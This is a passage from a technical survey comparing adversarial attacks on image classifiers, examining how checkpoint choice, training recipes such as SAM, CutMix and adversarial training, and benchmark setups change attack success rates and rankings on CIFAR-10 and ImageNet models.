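A³ has the higher success rate on eleven of the twelve models, by between 0.31 and 0.98 points. ACG is ahead only on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. ACG would therefore have looked stronger in a paper that tested the two attacks on TRADES alone. This could easily have happened, because TRADES was one of the two defences that researchers commonly used to test new attacks when RobustBench began. Adding any one of the other eleven models would have given A³ the higher average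 (own arithmetic).

Both rates in a row include the same clean errors, so clean accuracy can't explain the reversal on TRADES. The reversal could reflect a real difference in how the attacks suit that model, or it could be chance. If both groups attacked all 10,000 test images, ACG's lead amounts to 19 images. The survey gives one figure for each attack and model and doesn't indicate how much it would vary between runs. ACG makes no random choices once it has a starting point, so any variation in its results should come mainly from where it starts.

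A³'s overall lead is harder to attribute to chance. If the attacks were equally strong and each result were an independent coin toss, A³ would win on at least eleven of twelve models only about 0.3% of the time (own arithmetic). This figure overstates the evidence, since several models were trained with the same methods and so are not fully independent. The lead might also reflect how much computation each attack used in its paper, rather than the quality of its search. Repeated runs on TRADES with equal computation would show whether ACG is stronger there.

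Gubri and colleagues ran each attack three times, with new images, source models and random seeds, and reported the standard deviation, which helps readers interpret close results. Against PyTorch's ResNet-50, for example, two combinations of earlier techniques succeeded on 81.2% and 80.9% of images, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.7 points. These results don't establish which combination is stronger. The size of this variation can't be applied to A³ and ACG, however, because the test images and target weights in those evaluations stayed fixed.

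The ranking also applies only to the 2022 versions of the attacks. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReACG, which automatically modifies ACG's search direction and step size. They report that it outperforms ACG, particularly on ImageNet models. A half-point improvement over ACG on these twelve CIFAR-10 models would overturn A³'s average lead.

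### Identifying a checkpoint by its clean accuracy

Two of the models in the table are named "WRN-70-16, ULAT", but their clean errors are 8.90% and 14.71%, so they are different checkpoints. A³ succeeds on 34.22% of images against the first and 42.92% against the second, a difference about twenty times its average lead over ACG. If one paper had tested A³ on the more accurate checkpoint, another had tested ACG on the less accurate one, and both had given only the model's name, ACG would have appeared eight points stronger, although A³ has the higher success rate on both checkpoints (own arithmetic).

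Matching clean accuracies can also be evidence that two papers used the same weights. Luo and colleagues tested their attack, SSAH, on a TRADES model with a clean error of 15.08%, and Liu and colleagues tested A³ on a TRADES model with the same clean error. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that the two were probably the same model.

The inference seems sound in this case. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so one image changes the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. If separately trained copies of the model varied in clean accuracy with a standard deviation of, say, 0.3 points, two of them would agree to the second decimal only about 1% of the time (own arithmetic). Both papers also describe the same architecture and defence, and a checkpoint matching that description was publicly available. Both groups are much more likely to have downloaded it than to have trained separate models and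 got the same result.

The clean error also helps resolve a citation error in the survey, which cites a paper about a different defence, feature scattering, for the TRADES model. Luo and colleagues tested SSAH on both defences. Their feature-scattering model had a clean accuracy of 89.98% and their TRADES model 84.92%, so the survey's clean error of 15.08% belongs to TRADES.

A match is much weaker evidence if the papers round their figures or there are many possible checkpoints. The LBGAT and AWP models in the table have clean errors of 11.78% and 11.75%, which both round to 11.8%, but they have different architectures, and A³'s success rates on them differ by more than seven points. timm has many ResNet-50 checkpoints with similar accuracy, and these can't be told apart by architecture either.

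Papers that report different accuracies may still have used the same weights. Luo and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.15%, almost exactly the 76.13% that PyTorch lists for its older file. Zhang and colleagues measured 74.61% for their ResNet-50 from torchvision, which matches neither of the library's two files. They may well have used the older file but prepared the images differently. Their accuracy corresponds to a clean error of 25.39%, which the survey miscopies as 24.39%.

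Naming the specific weights file would avoid this guesswork. Papers can still misidentify models from a shared collection, though. Fenaux and Kerschbaum note that the A³ paper mislabels a WRN-28-10 model from RobustBench as a WRN-34-10.

### The same checkpoint but different aims

After matching the two TRADES models, the survey compares the attacks on them and finds success rates of 21.32% for SSAH and 46.99% for A³. The gap widens when inputs the model misclassifies without an attack are excluded, with conditional rates of 7.3% and 37.6% (own arithmetic). Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that SSAH probably uses the available information inefficiently against defended models.

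The perturbation limits do not rule out a comparison. Luo and colleagues limited changes to 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm when they attacked defended models. This is also RobustBench's usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the two attacks had the same limit if Liu and colleagues kept to it.

But Luo and colleagues designed SSAH to make changes that people would not notice, rather than to cause as many errors as possible within that limit. SSAH alters the model's internal representation of an image, and its objective penalizes changes to the image's low-frequency content, such as basic shapes and smooth areas. Because of this penalty, the attack may avoid a perturbation that would fool the model but change too much of that content. A³ has no such penalty and can use the full limit. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 model, SSAH's largest change to a pixel value was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas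 a limit of 8/255 would allow about 0.03.

Of the four attacks that Luo and colleagues ran on TRADES, SSAH was the strongest, reducing the model's accuracy from 84.92% to 78.68%. The well-known Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for small perturbations, reduced it to 81.24%, and the other two left it above 84%. By comparison, A³ reduced it to 53.01%. Much of the gap between SSAH and A³ may arise because SSAH keeps its changes hard to see. One could measure this effect by running SSAH on the same checkpoint without the low-frequency penalty.

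## Experiments that change only how the model was trained

Some researchers isolate the effect of training by training one architecture several times, changing one part of the recipe each time, and running the same attack on each model. Most of these experiments vary the source model of a transfer attack and keep the targets fixed. The targets' clean errors are then the same for every source, so any difference in success must come from the perturbations.

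### Random seed

The smallest change is a new random seed, which gives the network different initial weights. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed. Two copies served as sources and 100 as targets. On each source, they computed 100 adversarial examples for each of 100 test images. Each example from one source had a counterpart from the other made with identical attack settings, so the two differed only because of the seed.

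The matching examples had the same outcome against a target 80% of the time in untargeted attacks and 82% in targeted ones. Much of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target from either source. When Katzir and Elovici left these out, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

Those lower figures probably exaggerate how much the seed matters. Leaving out shared failures removes only cases of agreement, so the rate had to fall. The untargeted figures imply that this removed about 73% of the outcomes (own arithmetic). The attack also matters, because it was a white-box version of HopSkipJump, which moves along the boundary between two of the source's classes and ends very close to it. A small shift in the boundary can undo such an example, so examples well past the boundary would probably give more consistent results.

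Agreement on individual examples is also weak evidence of average success, since two sources could fool the targets equally often using different images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that designed BIA, provide better evidence on averages in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* They trained each source with three seeds. PGD examples from their standard CIFAR-10 source, a ResNet-18, fooled a ResNet-50 on 54.3% of images at a budget of 4/255, with an error bar of ±2.9 points. The error bars for the other three targets were between ±1.9 and ±2.3 points.

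A new seed therefore seems to change average success by a few points under an ordinary recipe. That could reverse the order of two attacks one point apart if each ran on a different copy of the source. Some recipes are much less stable. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues trained sources with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image. Attacks made on these sources fooled MobileNetV2 on 65.2% of images at 8/255, with an error bar of ±16.4 points.

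### Stopping point

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested whether later checkpoints from a training run, which are usually more accurate, are also better sources for transfer attacks. They trained one ResNet-50 for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 and another for 90 epochs on ImageNet, and ran I-FGSM on the weights from every epoch. They evaluated each network's attacks against ten fully trained target models, using only images that all ten classified correctly.

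On CIFAR-10, transfer to every target peaked between passes 51 and 55. Attacks made with a checkpoint from this period had an average success rate of 70.2% at a budget of 4/255, compared with 56.1% for the final weights. Clean accuracy rose at the end of training while transfer fell. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where the success rate was 20.0% with the earlier checkpoint and 17.8% with the final one. Success against two vision transformers there levelled off late in training instead of falling. Gubri and colleagues chose the earlier checkpoints using separate images and targets, so the choice did not depend on the final test results.

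The peak depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. In the standard CIFAR-10 schedule, the rate fell tenfold after 50 passes and again after 100. When Gubri and colleagues made a single cut at a different time, the peak moved with it, though the peak was smaller if the cut came after only 25 passes. There was no peak when the learning rate stayed constant. We therefore can't tell from the number of passes alone whether a checkpoint will be a good source.

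Earlier researchers had suggested that networks learn robust features, which still predict the class after a small adversarial change, before non-robust ones. To test this, Gubri and colleagues trained source models on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If the earlier researchers were right, transfer should have fallen during training on the robust version and risen on the other, but it peaked and then fell on both.

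They propose that the cause is sharpness, meaning how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly. Sharpness dropped abruptly at each learning-rate cut, just as transfer peaked, and then slowly increased. This is only a correlation, so they also trained sources with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights w whose neighbours have low loss too:

minimise over w: max L(w + v), over all v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ

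The radius ρ sets the size of the neighbourhood. SAM approximates the maximum by taking one step that raises the loss, then updates the weights with the gradient found there. This roughly doubles the computation. With an unusually large ρ, SAM raised the ResNet-50's average transfer success from 17.8% to 48.8% on ImageNet and from 56.1% to 85.5% on CIFAR-10, without early stopping.

These results support the sharpness explanation but don't prove it, because SAM also changes other properties of a network. Gubri and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, did not improve transfer. For two of the three network sizes they tested, the best weight decay setting was the one used to train the targets.

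### Augmentation and labels

Many recent training recipes raise clean accuracy by mixing training images or softening their labels. Several experiments suggest that these techniques make the network a worse source model for transfer attacks.

Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, trained ResNet-18 source models on ImageNet with different augmentations, including Cutout, which blanks out part of each image. They used each source to attack nine target models with TI-DI-MI-TG, an iterated attack that combines momentum with transformations of the image and gradient. The averages below are this report's own calculations.

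| Training of the ResNet-18 source | Average success on nine targets |
|---|---|
| Standard | 60.4% |
| Cutout | 58.4% |
| Mixup | 53.5% |
| CutMix | 52.0% |
| CutMix, with labels from another network | 78.3% |

All three augmentations in their standard form lowered success against all nine targets. The last row shows that the labels matter as much as the images. If CutMix pastes part of a cat photograph over 30% of a dog photograph, it usually labels the result 70% dog and 30% cat. For the last source, Yang and colleagues kept the mixed images but replaced these labels with the class probabilities predicted by a normally trained ResNet-18, which also cover other classes that the image resembles. This raised average success by 26 points.

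On CIFAR-10, training on the predicted labels had little effect without CutMix. Adversarial examples from a ResNet-18 source trained on these labels fooled DenseNet-121 on 74.1% of images, compared with 73.0% for a standard source, and MobileNetV2 on 68.2%, compared with 70.0%. The network supplying the labels was almost fully confident about ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so its labels were nearly identical to the originals. Adding CutMix raised the success rates to 90.7% on DenseNet-121 and 87.8% on MobileNetV2.

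Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of each augmentation and used three seeds per setting. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the standard source's 54.3% fell to 34.7% when mixup was applied with 10% probability during training, and to 18.5% at 90%. CutMix at the same two strengths gave 29.3% and 13.5%. Label smoothing of 0.1, the amount in the recipe for torchvision's newer ResNet-50, gave 33.4%. The weakest form of Cutout lowered the figure only to 51.5%. All the drops except Cutout's are far larger than the few points that a new seed causes.

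Zhang and colleagues explain such differences by two properties of the source. One is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the source F and the target G for the same image:

similarity = (∇ₓℓ_F · ∇ₓℓ_G) / (‖∇ₓℓ_F‖₂ ‖∇ₓℓ_G‖₂)

When similarity is high, a step that raises the source's loss also tends to raise the target's. The other property, smoothness, is how little the source's gradient changes as the image changes. Zhang and colleagues measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, with lower values meaning a smoother model. On a smooth source, the direction found at the original image remains useful farther from that image.

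Mixing images and labels during training mainly reduces the source model's similarity to the target. The average similarity between a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG-16 was 0.141. It fell to 0.036 when the ResNet-18 was trained with CutMix and to 0.035 with mixup. Label smoothing made the source model smoother, but similarity fell to 0.047 and transfer got worse.

Across the source models, similarity and smoothness together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variance in success, depending on the target and budget. On CIFAR-10, similarity mattered less and smoothness mattered more as the budget grew. Against ResNet-50, the correlation between similarity and success fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 to 0.75. The best source model for a small budget may therefore not be the best for a large one.

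The standard source did better than the CutMix source even against a VGG-16 that was also trained with CutMix, succeeding on 79.5% of images compared with 54.6%. When the target was trained with mixup or label smoothing, standard sources also did better than sources trained the same way as the target.

This gives some reason to expect torchvision's newer ResNet-50 checkpoint to be a worse source than the older one, even though its clean accuracy is almost five points higher, because its recipe includes mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. But the recipe also averages the weights during training, and Gubri and colleagues found that a form of weight averaging improved ImageNet transfer slightly, from 17.8% to 20.8%. None of these experiments tested the full recipe. Running the same attack from both checkpoints would show which is the better source.

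### Adversarial training

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but a small amount of it can produce a much better source model. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), using networks trained on very small adversarial perturbations. Gubri and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 weights from that work that were trained with perturbations of Euclidean length at most 0.1. The average success rate on their ten ImageNet targets was 49.7%, compared with 17.8% for the standard source.

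Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained source models at a range of perturbation sizes and found that transfer first rose and then fell as the perturbations grew, on both of their datasets. In their account, a little adversarial training quickly makes the model smoother while reducing gradient similarity only slightly. Beyond some point the model is already very smooth, but larger perturbations keep reducing similarity.

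Whether a slightly robust source helps also depends on the attack budget. The table gives averages for Gubri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sources over the nine targets they report separately (own calculation).

| Attack budget | Standard source | Slightly robust source | SAM source, large ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 26.8% | 19.8% | 47.5% |
| 4/255 | 57.4% | 63.7% | 86.3% |
| 8/255 | 84.4% | 95.2% | 99.0% |

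The slightly robust source is seven points worse than the standard one at the smallest budget and eleven points better at the largest, so a test at only one budget could have favored either source.

Which source works better also depends on the target. On ImageNet at 4/255, the SAM source did better than the slightly robust one against another ResNet-50 (85.7% to 76.3%), but the slightly robust source did better against Inception-v3 (40.8% to 20.5%) and the vision transformer ViT-B (17.4% to 4.0%). The slightly robust source had the greatest advantage on targets least like the source.

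Adversarially trained targets also reverse the pattern seen with CutMix, because a source trained the same way as the target helps. Zhang and colleagues tested two such VGG-16 targets. Against the more heavily trained one, attacks from their standard source succeeded on 22.5% of images, while attacks from a source with matching adversarial training succeeded on 69.6%. A low transfer rate against a defended model may therefore reflect the source as much as the defence.

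### Clean accuracy as a guide to a good source

Among reasonably accurate networks, clean accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a source model for transfer attacks. The source does need some accuracy, because a network that has not learned the classes gives gradients of little use to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues also derived a theoretical lower bound on transfer that gets weaker as the source's clean error rises.

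Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between source accuracy and transfer success ranged from −0.26 to 0.29 across two datasets, eight combinations of dataset and target, and three budgets. They kept the gradient-penalised sources above 90% accuracy, and restricting the range tends to weaken a correlation. We can therefore infer little from this result about much less accurate sources.

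Gubri and colleagues' SAM experiments provide a more direct comparison. All the success rates below are at 4/255.

| Source and dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Average transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Standard | 69.8% | 13.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | SAM, usual ρ | 70.3% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 75.7% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SAM, large ρ | 74.5% | 48.8% |
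| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.5% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | SAM, large ρ | 94.6% | 85.5% |

The two CIFAR-10 networks have nearly the same accuracy, but their transfer success differs by 29 points. Among the ImageNet ResNet-50s, attacks transfer much better from the less accurate source. Readers therefore can't use a source's clean accuracy to correct for how well attacks transfer from it.

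*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) reports a more extreme case, in which adversarially trained models with clean accuracy of only about 60 to 65% were strong sources.

### Success rate and the size of the perturbation

In *How to Choose Your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack?* (2023), a study of 48 models from timm, Maho and colleagues object to ranking sources by success rate alone because robust sources produce larger perturbations, which are more likely to fool any target. Some of a robust source's apparent advantage may therefore come from making bigger changes rather than from finding better directions.

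A shared perturbation budget only partly prevents this. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 limits how much each pixel value can change, but not how many values change by the full amount. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the Euclidean length of the perturbation can range from zero to about 6.1 (own arithmetic, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1).

Maho and colleagues instead make this size, which they call distortion, central to the measurement. For them, a good source produces perturbations that fool the target while changing the image very little. Suppose source A fools a target on 80% of images with perturbations of length 6, and source B on 70% with perturbations of length 3. A has the higher success rate, but B might overtake A with perturbations of the same length. These numbers are invented, but the CIFAR-10 results above show a similar reversal, with the slightly robust source behind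 at 2/255 and ahead at 4/255 and 8/255.

Measuring distortion also allows a comparison with attacks that query the target directly. Maho and colleagues found that a transfer attack can do far worse than such an attack if the attacker picks the source at random. For attackers who can query the target, they therefore propose FiT, which sends a few queries before the attack and uses the answers to choose a source from the available models. Researchers comparing attacks can take the simpler precaution of reporting success at several perturbation budgets, along with the average perturbation size.

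### When training changes the ranking of attacks

The experiments so far show that training can change how well an attack transfers, often by tens of points. Several groups found this independently, on different datasets. Testing whether training also changes which attack ranks first requires running several attacks on each source model, which researchers have done less often.

Gubri and colleagues ran the most informative test. They added nine techniques to I-FGSM, one at a time, and ran each on a standard ResNet-50 and on one trained with SAM and a large ρ. The targets were ten ImageNet models from PyTorch. The table gives the average success rate at 4/255, with each technique's rank in brackets. I calculated the ranks.

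| Technique | What it does | Standard source | SAM source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | retrains the source briefly and attacks the saved copies | 53.5% (1) | 54.7% (6) |
| DI | randomly resizes the image | 47.0% (2) | 72.5% (1) |
| SGM | favours gradients that pass through skip connections | 29.3% (3) | 51.5% (8) |
| GN | randomly alters the source network | 27.8% (4) | 52.8% (7) |
| SI | uses rescaled versions of the image | 26.9% (5) | 56.7% (4) |
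| MI | adds momentum | 26.8% (6) | 59.6% (2) |
| RAP | looks for perturbations whose neighbours also work | 26.2% (7) | 56.2% (5) |
| VT | smooths the gradient using nearby points | 24.9% (8) | 59.4% (3) |
| NI | adds momentum with a look-ahead step | 22.3% (9) | 46.5% (9) |

LGV ranks first on the standard source but sixth on the SAM source, where DI leads by 12.9 points. Of the 36 pairs of techniques, 17 change order between the two sources (our calculation). The same technique leads on each source at budgets of 2/255 and 8/255.

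Clean errors cannot explain these reversals. The targets classified every attacked image correctly before the attack, and the two sources differ in clean accuracy by only 1.2 points. A reader could not tell from each source's architecture and accuracy alone that the ranking might change.

The change at the top of the ranking has a cause that may not apply to other attacks. LGV continues training the source with ordinary gradient descent, and Gubri and colleagues suggest this may conflict with the earlier SAM training. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence for this on CIFAR-10. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 at 4/255, LGV raised the success rate of a standard source from 36.4% to 53.4% but lowered that of a SAM source from 55.8% to 51.3%. When they used SAM for the extra training too, the SAM source's success rate rose to 63.4%.

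With LGV excluded, DI ranks first on both of Gubri and colleagues' sources, but 12 of the remaining 28 pairs still change order (own arithmetic). For example, a comparison of SGM and VT, neither of which retrains the network, would favor a different technique depending on the source. On the standard source, SGM had the higher success rate against all ten targets. On the SAM source, VT had the higher rate against nine, and SGM led by 0.1 points on the tenth.

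The training recipe can determine whether a technique helps. Plain I-FGSM succeeded on 17.8% of images when the source model had standard training and 48.8% when it was trained with SAM. Adding NI raised the standard model's rate to 22.3% but slightly lowered the SAM model's, to 46.5%.

Yang and colleagues, however, found the same ranking whichever way the source model was trained, with TI-DI-MI-TG strongest, momentum I-FGSM second and FGSM weakest. They used ImageNet models of three architectures, with one version of each trained in the standard way and another trained with CutMix and predicted labels. This is a less demanding test of whether training affects ranking, because the three attacks largely build on one another and differ widely in strength. Closely matched attacks that work in different ways, such as SGM and VT, are more likely to switch ranks.

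Gubri and colleagues repeated the training with different seeds on CIFAR-10, but their ImageNet comparison of attack rankings appears to rest on one source model per recipe. Because the same source model produced the perturbations for all ten targets, agreement across those targets doesn't rule out a peculiarity of that model. Some reversals also involve gaps so small that a new seed could change the order, such as the 0.1 points between SI and MI on the standard source.

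The SAM source model was also trained to make attacks transfer well, and its training recipe probably differs more from the standard one than those of most public checkpoints do. Running the same nine techniques with each of torchvision's two ResNet-50 checkpoints as the source would show whether choosing between ordinary public checkpoints can also change the ranking. Training several new copies with each recipe would measure the effect of the random seed.

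## Benchmarks that rerun transfer attacks on one set of models

Benchmarks that rerun many attacks with the same images, perturbation budget and model weights remove most of the differences that make published success rates hard to compare. The benchmarks in this section mostly include one checkpoint per architecture, so when the ranking of attacks changes between two models, either the architecture or the training could be the cause. A few results come close to separating these effects, because some of the models have the same or nearly the same architecture.

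### How TA-Bench compares attacks

TA-Bench, which Li and colleagues built in 2023, compares more than 30 attack methods on 25 ImageNet models. Ten models from timm serve as both sources and targets, ranging from older convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 and VGG-19, to vision transformers. The other 15 are only targets. The attacks perturb 5,000 images that every target classifies correctly, usually with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The benchmark reports the targets' average accuracy on the perturbed images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

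Most methods in TA-Bench are additions to a basic attack loop. Li and colleagues tested them with two such loops, plain I-FGSM and the best combination of existing techniques they found in a search. At every step, the combined loop adds random noise to the image, drops half of the perturbation's patches, randomly resizes and shifts the image, and applies momentum. Averaged over the ten sources, it reduced the targets' accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% for I-FGSM.

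The ranking of attacks depended on the source model. For example, FIA and NAA both disrupt important features in one of the source's middle layers, but they calculate importance differently. When Li and colleagues added them to I-FGSM, FIA was stronger on two of the ten sources, ResNet-50 (68.48% target accuracy, compared with 70.34% for NAA) and VGG-19 (71.86%, compared with 78.41%). NAA was stronger on the other eight, by between 4.8 and 16.4 points (own arithmetic). A paper that used only those two older networks as sources would have ranked FIA first. But the ten sources differ in architecture as well as training, so this result alone doesn't show that the weights matter.

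### Three transformers with nearly the same architecture

Three of the sources, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, provide a better test. Li and colleagues say that they have the same architecture but perform very differently as sources. BEiT models usually encode the positions of image patches differently from the other two, so ViT-B and DeiT-B are the closest match.

The clearest difference involves self-ensemble (SE), an attack on vision transformers. A vision transformer passes an extra vector, the class token, through all its blocks, and the final layer predicts the class from the last block's version of that token. SE also feeds the tokens from earlier blocks into the final layer and adds up the losses, so the attacker fools many partial versions of the network at once.

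The table shows the targets' average accuracy when Li and colleagues used the combined optimizer with and without SE.

| Source | Nine main targets, without SE | Nine main targets, with SE | 15 further targets, without SE | 15 further targets, with SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 32.74% | 35.93% | 42.13% | 49.70% |
| DeiT-B | 36.58% | 18.61% | 48.85% | 36.42% |
| BEiT-B | 33.72% | 24.70% | 42.27% | 38.79% |

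SE weakened the attack on ViT-B and strengthened it on the other two models. With DeiT-B, it halved the targets' accuracy, but a researcher who tested it only on ViT-B would have concluded that it weakens the attack.

Several other explanations are unlikely. With 5,000 images, sampling error would rarely produce a gap as large as the 3.2 points on ViT-B, and the gap grew to 7.6 points on the 15 further targets. Those 15 targets were the same for every source, so the choice of targets can't explain the reversal. Tuning can't explain it either, because Li and colleagues kept SE's original settings for all three sources. The reversal also appeared when they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Under that limit, SE raised the targets' accuracy from 43.36% to 53.60% on ViT-B but lowered it from 51.06% to 32.28% on DeiT-B.

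The weights are therefore the most likely cause. The final layer is normally trained to classify from the last block's token only, so how well it can classify from earlier tokens probably depends on what the network has learned to put in them. If they contain little information about the class, SE's extra losses will mostly add noise.

It is harder to say which part of the training matters. The names DeiT and BEiT refer to training methods as well as networks. DeiT models learn partly from the outputs of another network, and BEiT is named after a form of pre-training borrowed from the language model BERT. But Li and colleagues don't name the exact weights files, so differences in training data, augmentation or pre-training could all be responsible.

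The choice between these checkpoints also changes the wider ranking. TA-Bench includes eleven methods that change how the attacker computes gradients and work on both ViT-B and DeiT-B. With the combined optimizer and the 15 further targets, SE ranked sixth of the eleven on ViT-B and first on DeiT-B. Of the 55 pairs of methods, 14 changed order (own arithmetic). Some of these changes may come from tuning, since Li and colleagues chose settings such as the middle layer separately for each source. But SE and PNA, which leaves out gradients that pass through the attention layers, both kept their original settings and still changed order. PNA beat SE by 5.3 points on ViT-B and trailed it by 1.3 points on DeiT-B.

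The reversal depends on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, SE helped on all three sources, though much less on ViT-B (from 13.16% to 11.38%) than on DeiT-B (from 20.68% to 4.36%). Yu and colleagues also tested SE on a ViT-B at 16/255, with a different attack loop. It usually helped, although they say it improved transfer to all targets. When they added SE to PGD, transfer improved to 15 of the 17 other targets but fell on ViT-L, a larger vision transformer, and Swin-B, a transformer that processes the image in shifting windows.

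### Five ways of training a ResNet-50 source

Li and colleagues also tested attack methods that consist mainly of retraining the source model. They used ResNet-50 networks released with the original papers for these methods, so their results include several sets of ResNet-50 weights.

RFA is their name for Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's slightly robust sources. DRA trains a network further so that following its gradients moves an image away from ordinary images of the same class. MoreBayesian, like LGV, attacks many sets of weights produced by further training. The table gives the average accuracy of the nine main targets.

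| ResNet-50 source | I-FGSM | Combined optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from timm | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% |

The combined optimizer was 52 points stronger than I-FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-50 but slightly weaker on DRA's weights. With DRA's weights, it was also weaker on the 15 further targets, where it left 68.80% accuracy compared with 65.76% for I-FGSM, and on the main targets at 16/255, where it left 14.66% compared with 13.43%. The gaps on DRA's weights are small and all come from one set of those weights.

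The best source also depended on the attack. RFA's weights were 40 points better than the ordinary ones with I-FGSM but seven points worse with the combined optimizer. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's idea would therefore look excellent or harmful depending on which attack a later paper used to test it.

One possible reason is that the optimizer and the retraining partly have the same effect. Noise, resizing and momentum help an attacker find directions that don't depend on small details of the source model, and adversarial training makes a model's gradients less dependent on such details. Applying the random changes to a source that is already smooth may add variation with little benefit. This would fit the results for RFA and DRA, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

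These weights, like the SAM-trained sources in the previous section, were mostly designed for attacking other models, so the results don't show how often choosing between ordinary public checkpoints changes how attacks rank.

### The same source against different targets

Yu and colleagues ran 12 attacks from 2023 or earlier against 18 targets, including transformers, spiking networks and dynamic networks, which adjust their computation to each image. With a single ResNet-50 as the source, the order of two of the strongest attacks, LinBP and SGM, depended on the type of target. When computing gradients, LinBP treats some of the source's nonlinear layers as linear, while SGM gives more weight to skip connections. The table gives their fooling rates, which count only images that fooled the source.

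| Target | LinBP | SGM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.50% | 85.40% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.88% | 84.62% |
| Inception-v3 | 55.60% | 42.50% |
| ViT-S/16 | 15.16% | 21.58% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 10.28% | 16.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.50% | 13.40% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 7.38% | 12.42% |
| Swin-B | 11.30% | 14.58% |

In the table, LinBP had a higher fooling rate than SGM against all three convolutional targets, but SGM had the higher rate against all five transformers. Both attacks fooled the source model on almost every image, and each target's clean errors are the same for both attacks, so neither the denominator of the fooling rate nor clean errors can explain the reversal.

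ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S/16 have similar architectures but different training, as do ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16, and SGM beat LinBP against all four. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with its own ResNet-50 and targets. LinBP led against VGG-16, by 87.7% to 73.2%, and SGM led against the transformers PiT and Swin, while the two tied against ViT at 18.9%. The type of architecture therefore explains this reversal better than a peculiarity of one target checkpoint does.

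The complete rankings support this. Yu and colleagues ran nine attacks from the ResNet-50, which gives 36 pairs of attacks. Only LinBP and IR change order between ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16, and they are 0.4 points apart on DeiT-B/16 (own arithmetic). IR fooled the source on fewer images than LinBP did. If we count only images that fooled both the source and the target, as a share of all images attacked, LinBP leads against both targets.

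Changing the target checkpoint thus affected the ranking much less than changing the source from ViT-B to DeiT-B did in TA-Bench. One reason may be that many of TA-Bench's methods alter the source's internal calculations or use its middle layers, so they depend on how the source was trained.

Yu and colleagues' results for simpler attacks fit this explanation. They ran six attacks, most of which change the optimizer or transform the image, with both ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16 as the source, and tested them against an ensemble that averages the outputs of all 18 targets. Of the 15 pairs of attacks, only the momentum attacks MI and NI changed order between the two sources, and they were less than half a point apart on both (own arithmetic). But simpler attacks do not always keep their order, since several of the techniques that changed order between Gubri and colleagues' standard and SAM sources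 were also of this kind.

Larger differences in how the target was trained can change which attack is stronger. Li and colleagues attacked adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and a vision transformer from RobustBench. With the combined optimizer, these models had 86.37% accuracy on perturbations from RFA's ResNet-50 and 92.97% on those from MoreBayesian, so RFA was the stronger attack. Against the nine ordinary targets, MoreBayesian had been stronger by 16 points. Li and colleagues attribute the change to RFA's use of adversarial training, which was also used for the three targets.

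Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, draw a similar conclusion from a larger benchmark of 30 transfer attacks and 29 attacks that query the target, with 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. They report that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy, and suggest that such models rely on similar frequencies in an image. The results for adversarial training fit this pattern, but the mixup, CutMix and label-smoothing experiments in the previous section do not, because ordinarily trained source models did better there than sources trained with the same recipe as the target.

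Zheng and colleagues also define transferability differently from the other benchmarks, as the number of images for which the target's predicted class changes. A perturbation that does nothing always scores zero on this measure, which is not true of the raw success rate. But the measure also counts images that move from a wrong class to the correct one or to another wrong class, so images that the target misclassified before the attack can still add to the count.

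### The TransferAttack review

The February 2026 review by Wang and colleagues covers more than one hundred attacks. They generated most of the untargeted examples on one ResNet-50 and tested them on eight normally trained models and five defences. Comparing the attacks in one framework showed that several newer methods did not improve on older ones. For example, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM transferred less well than the earlier VMI-FGSM.

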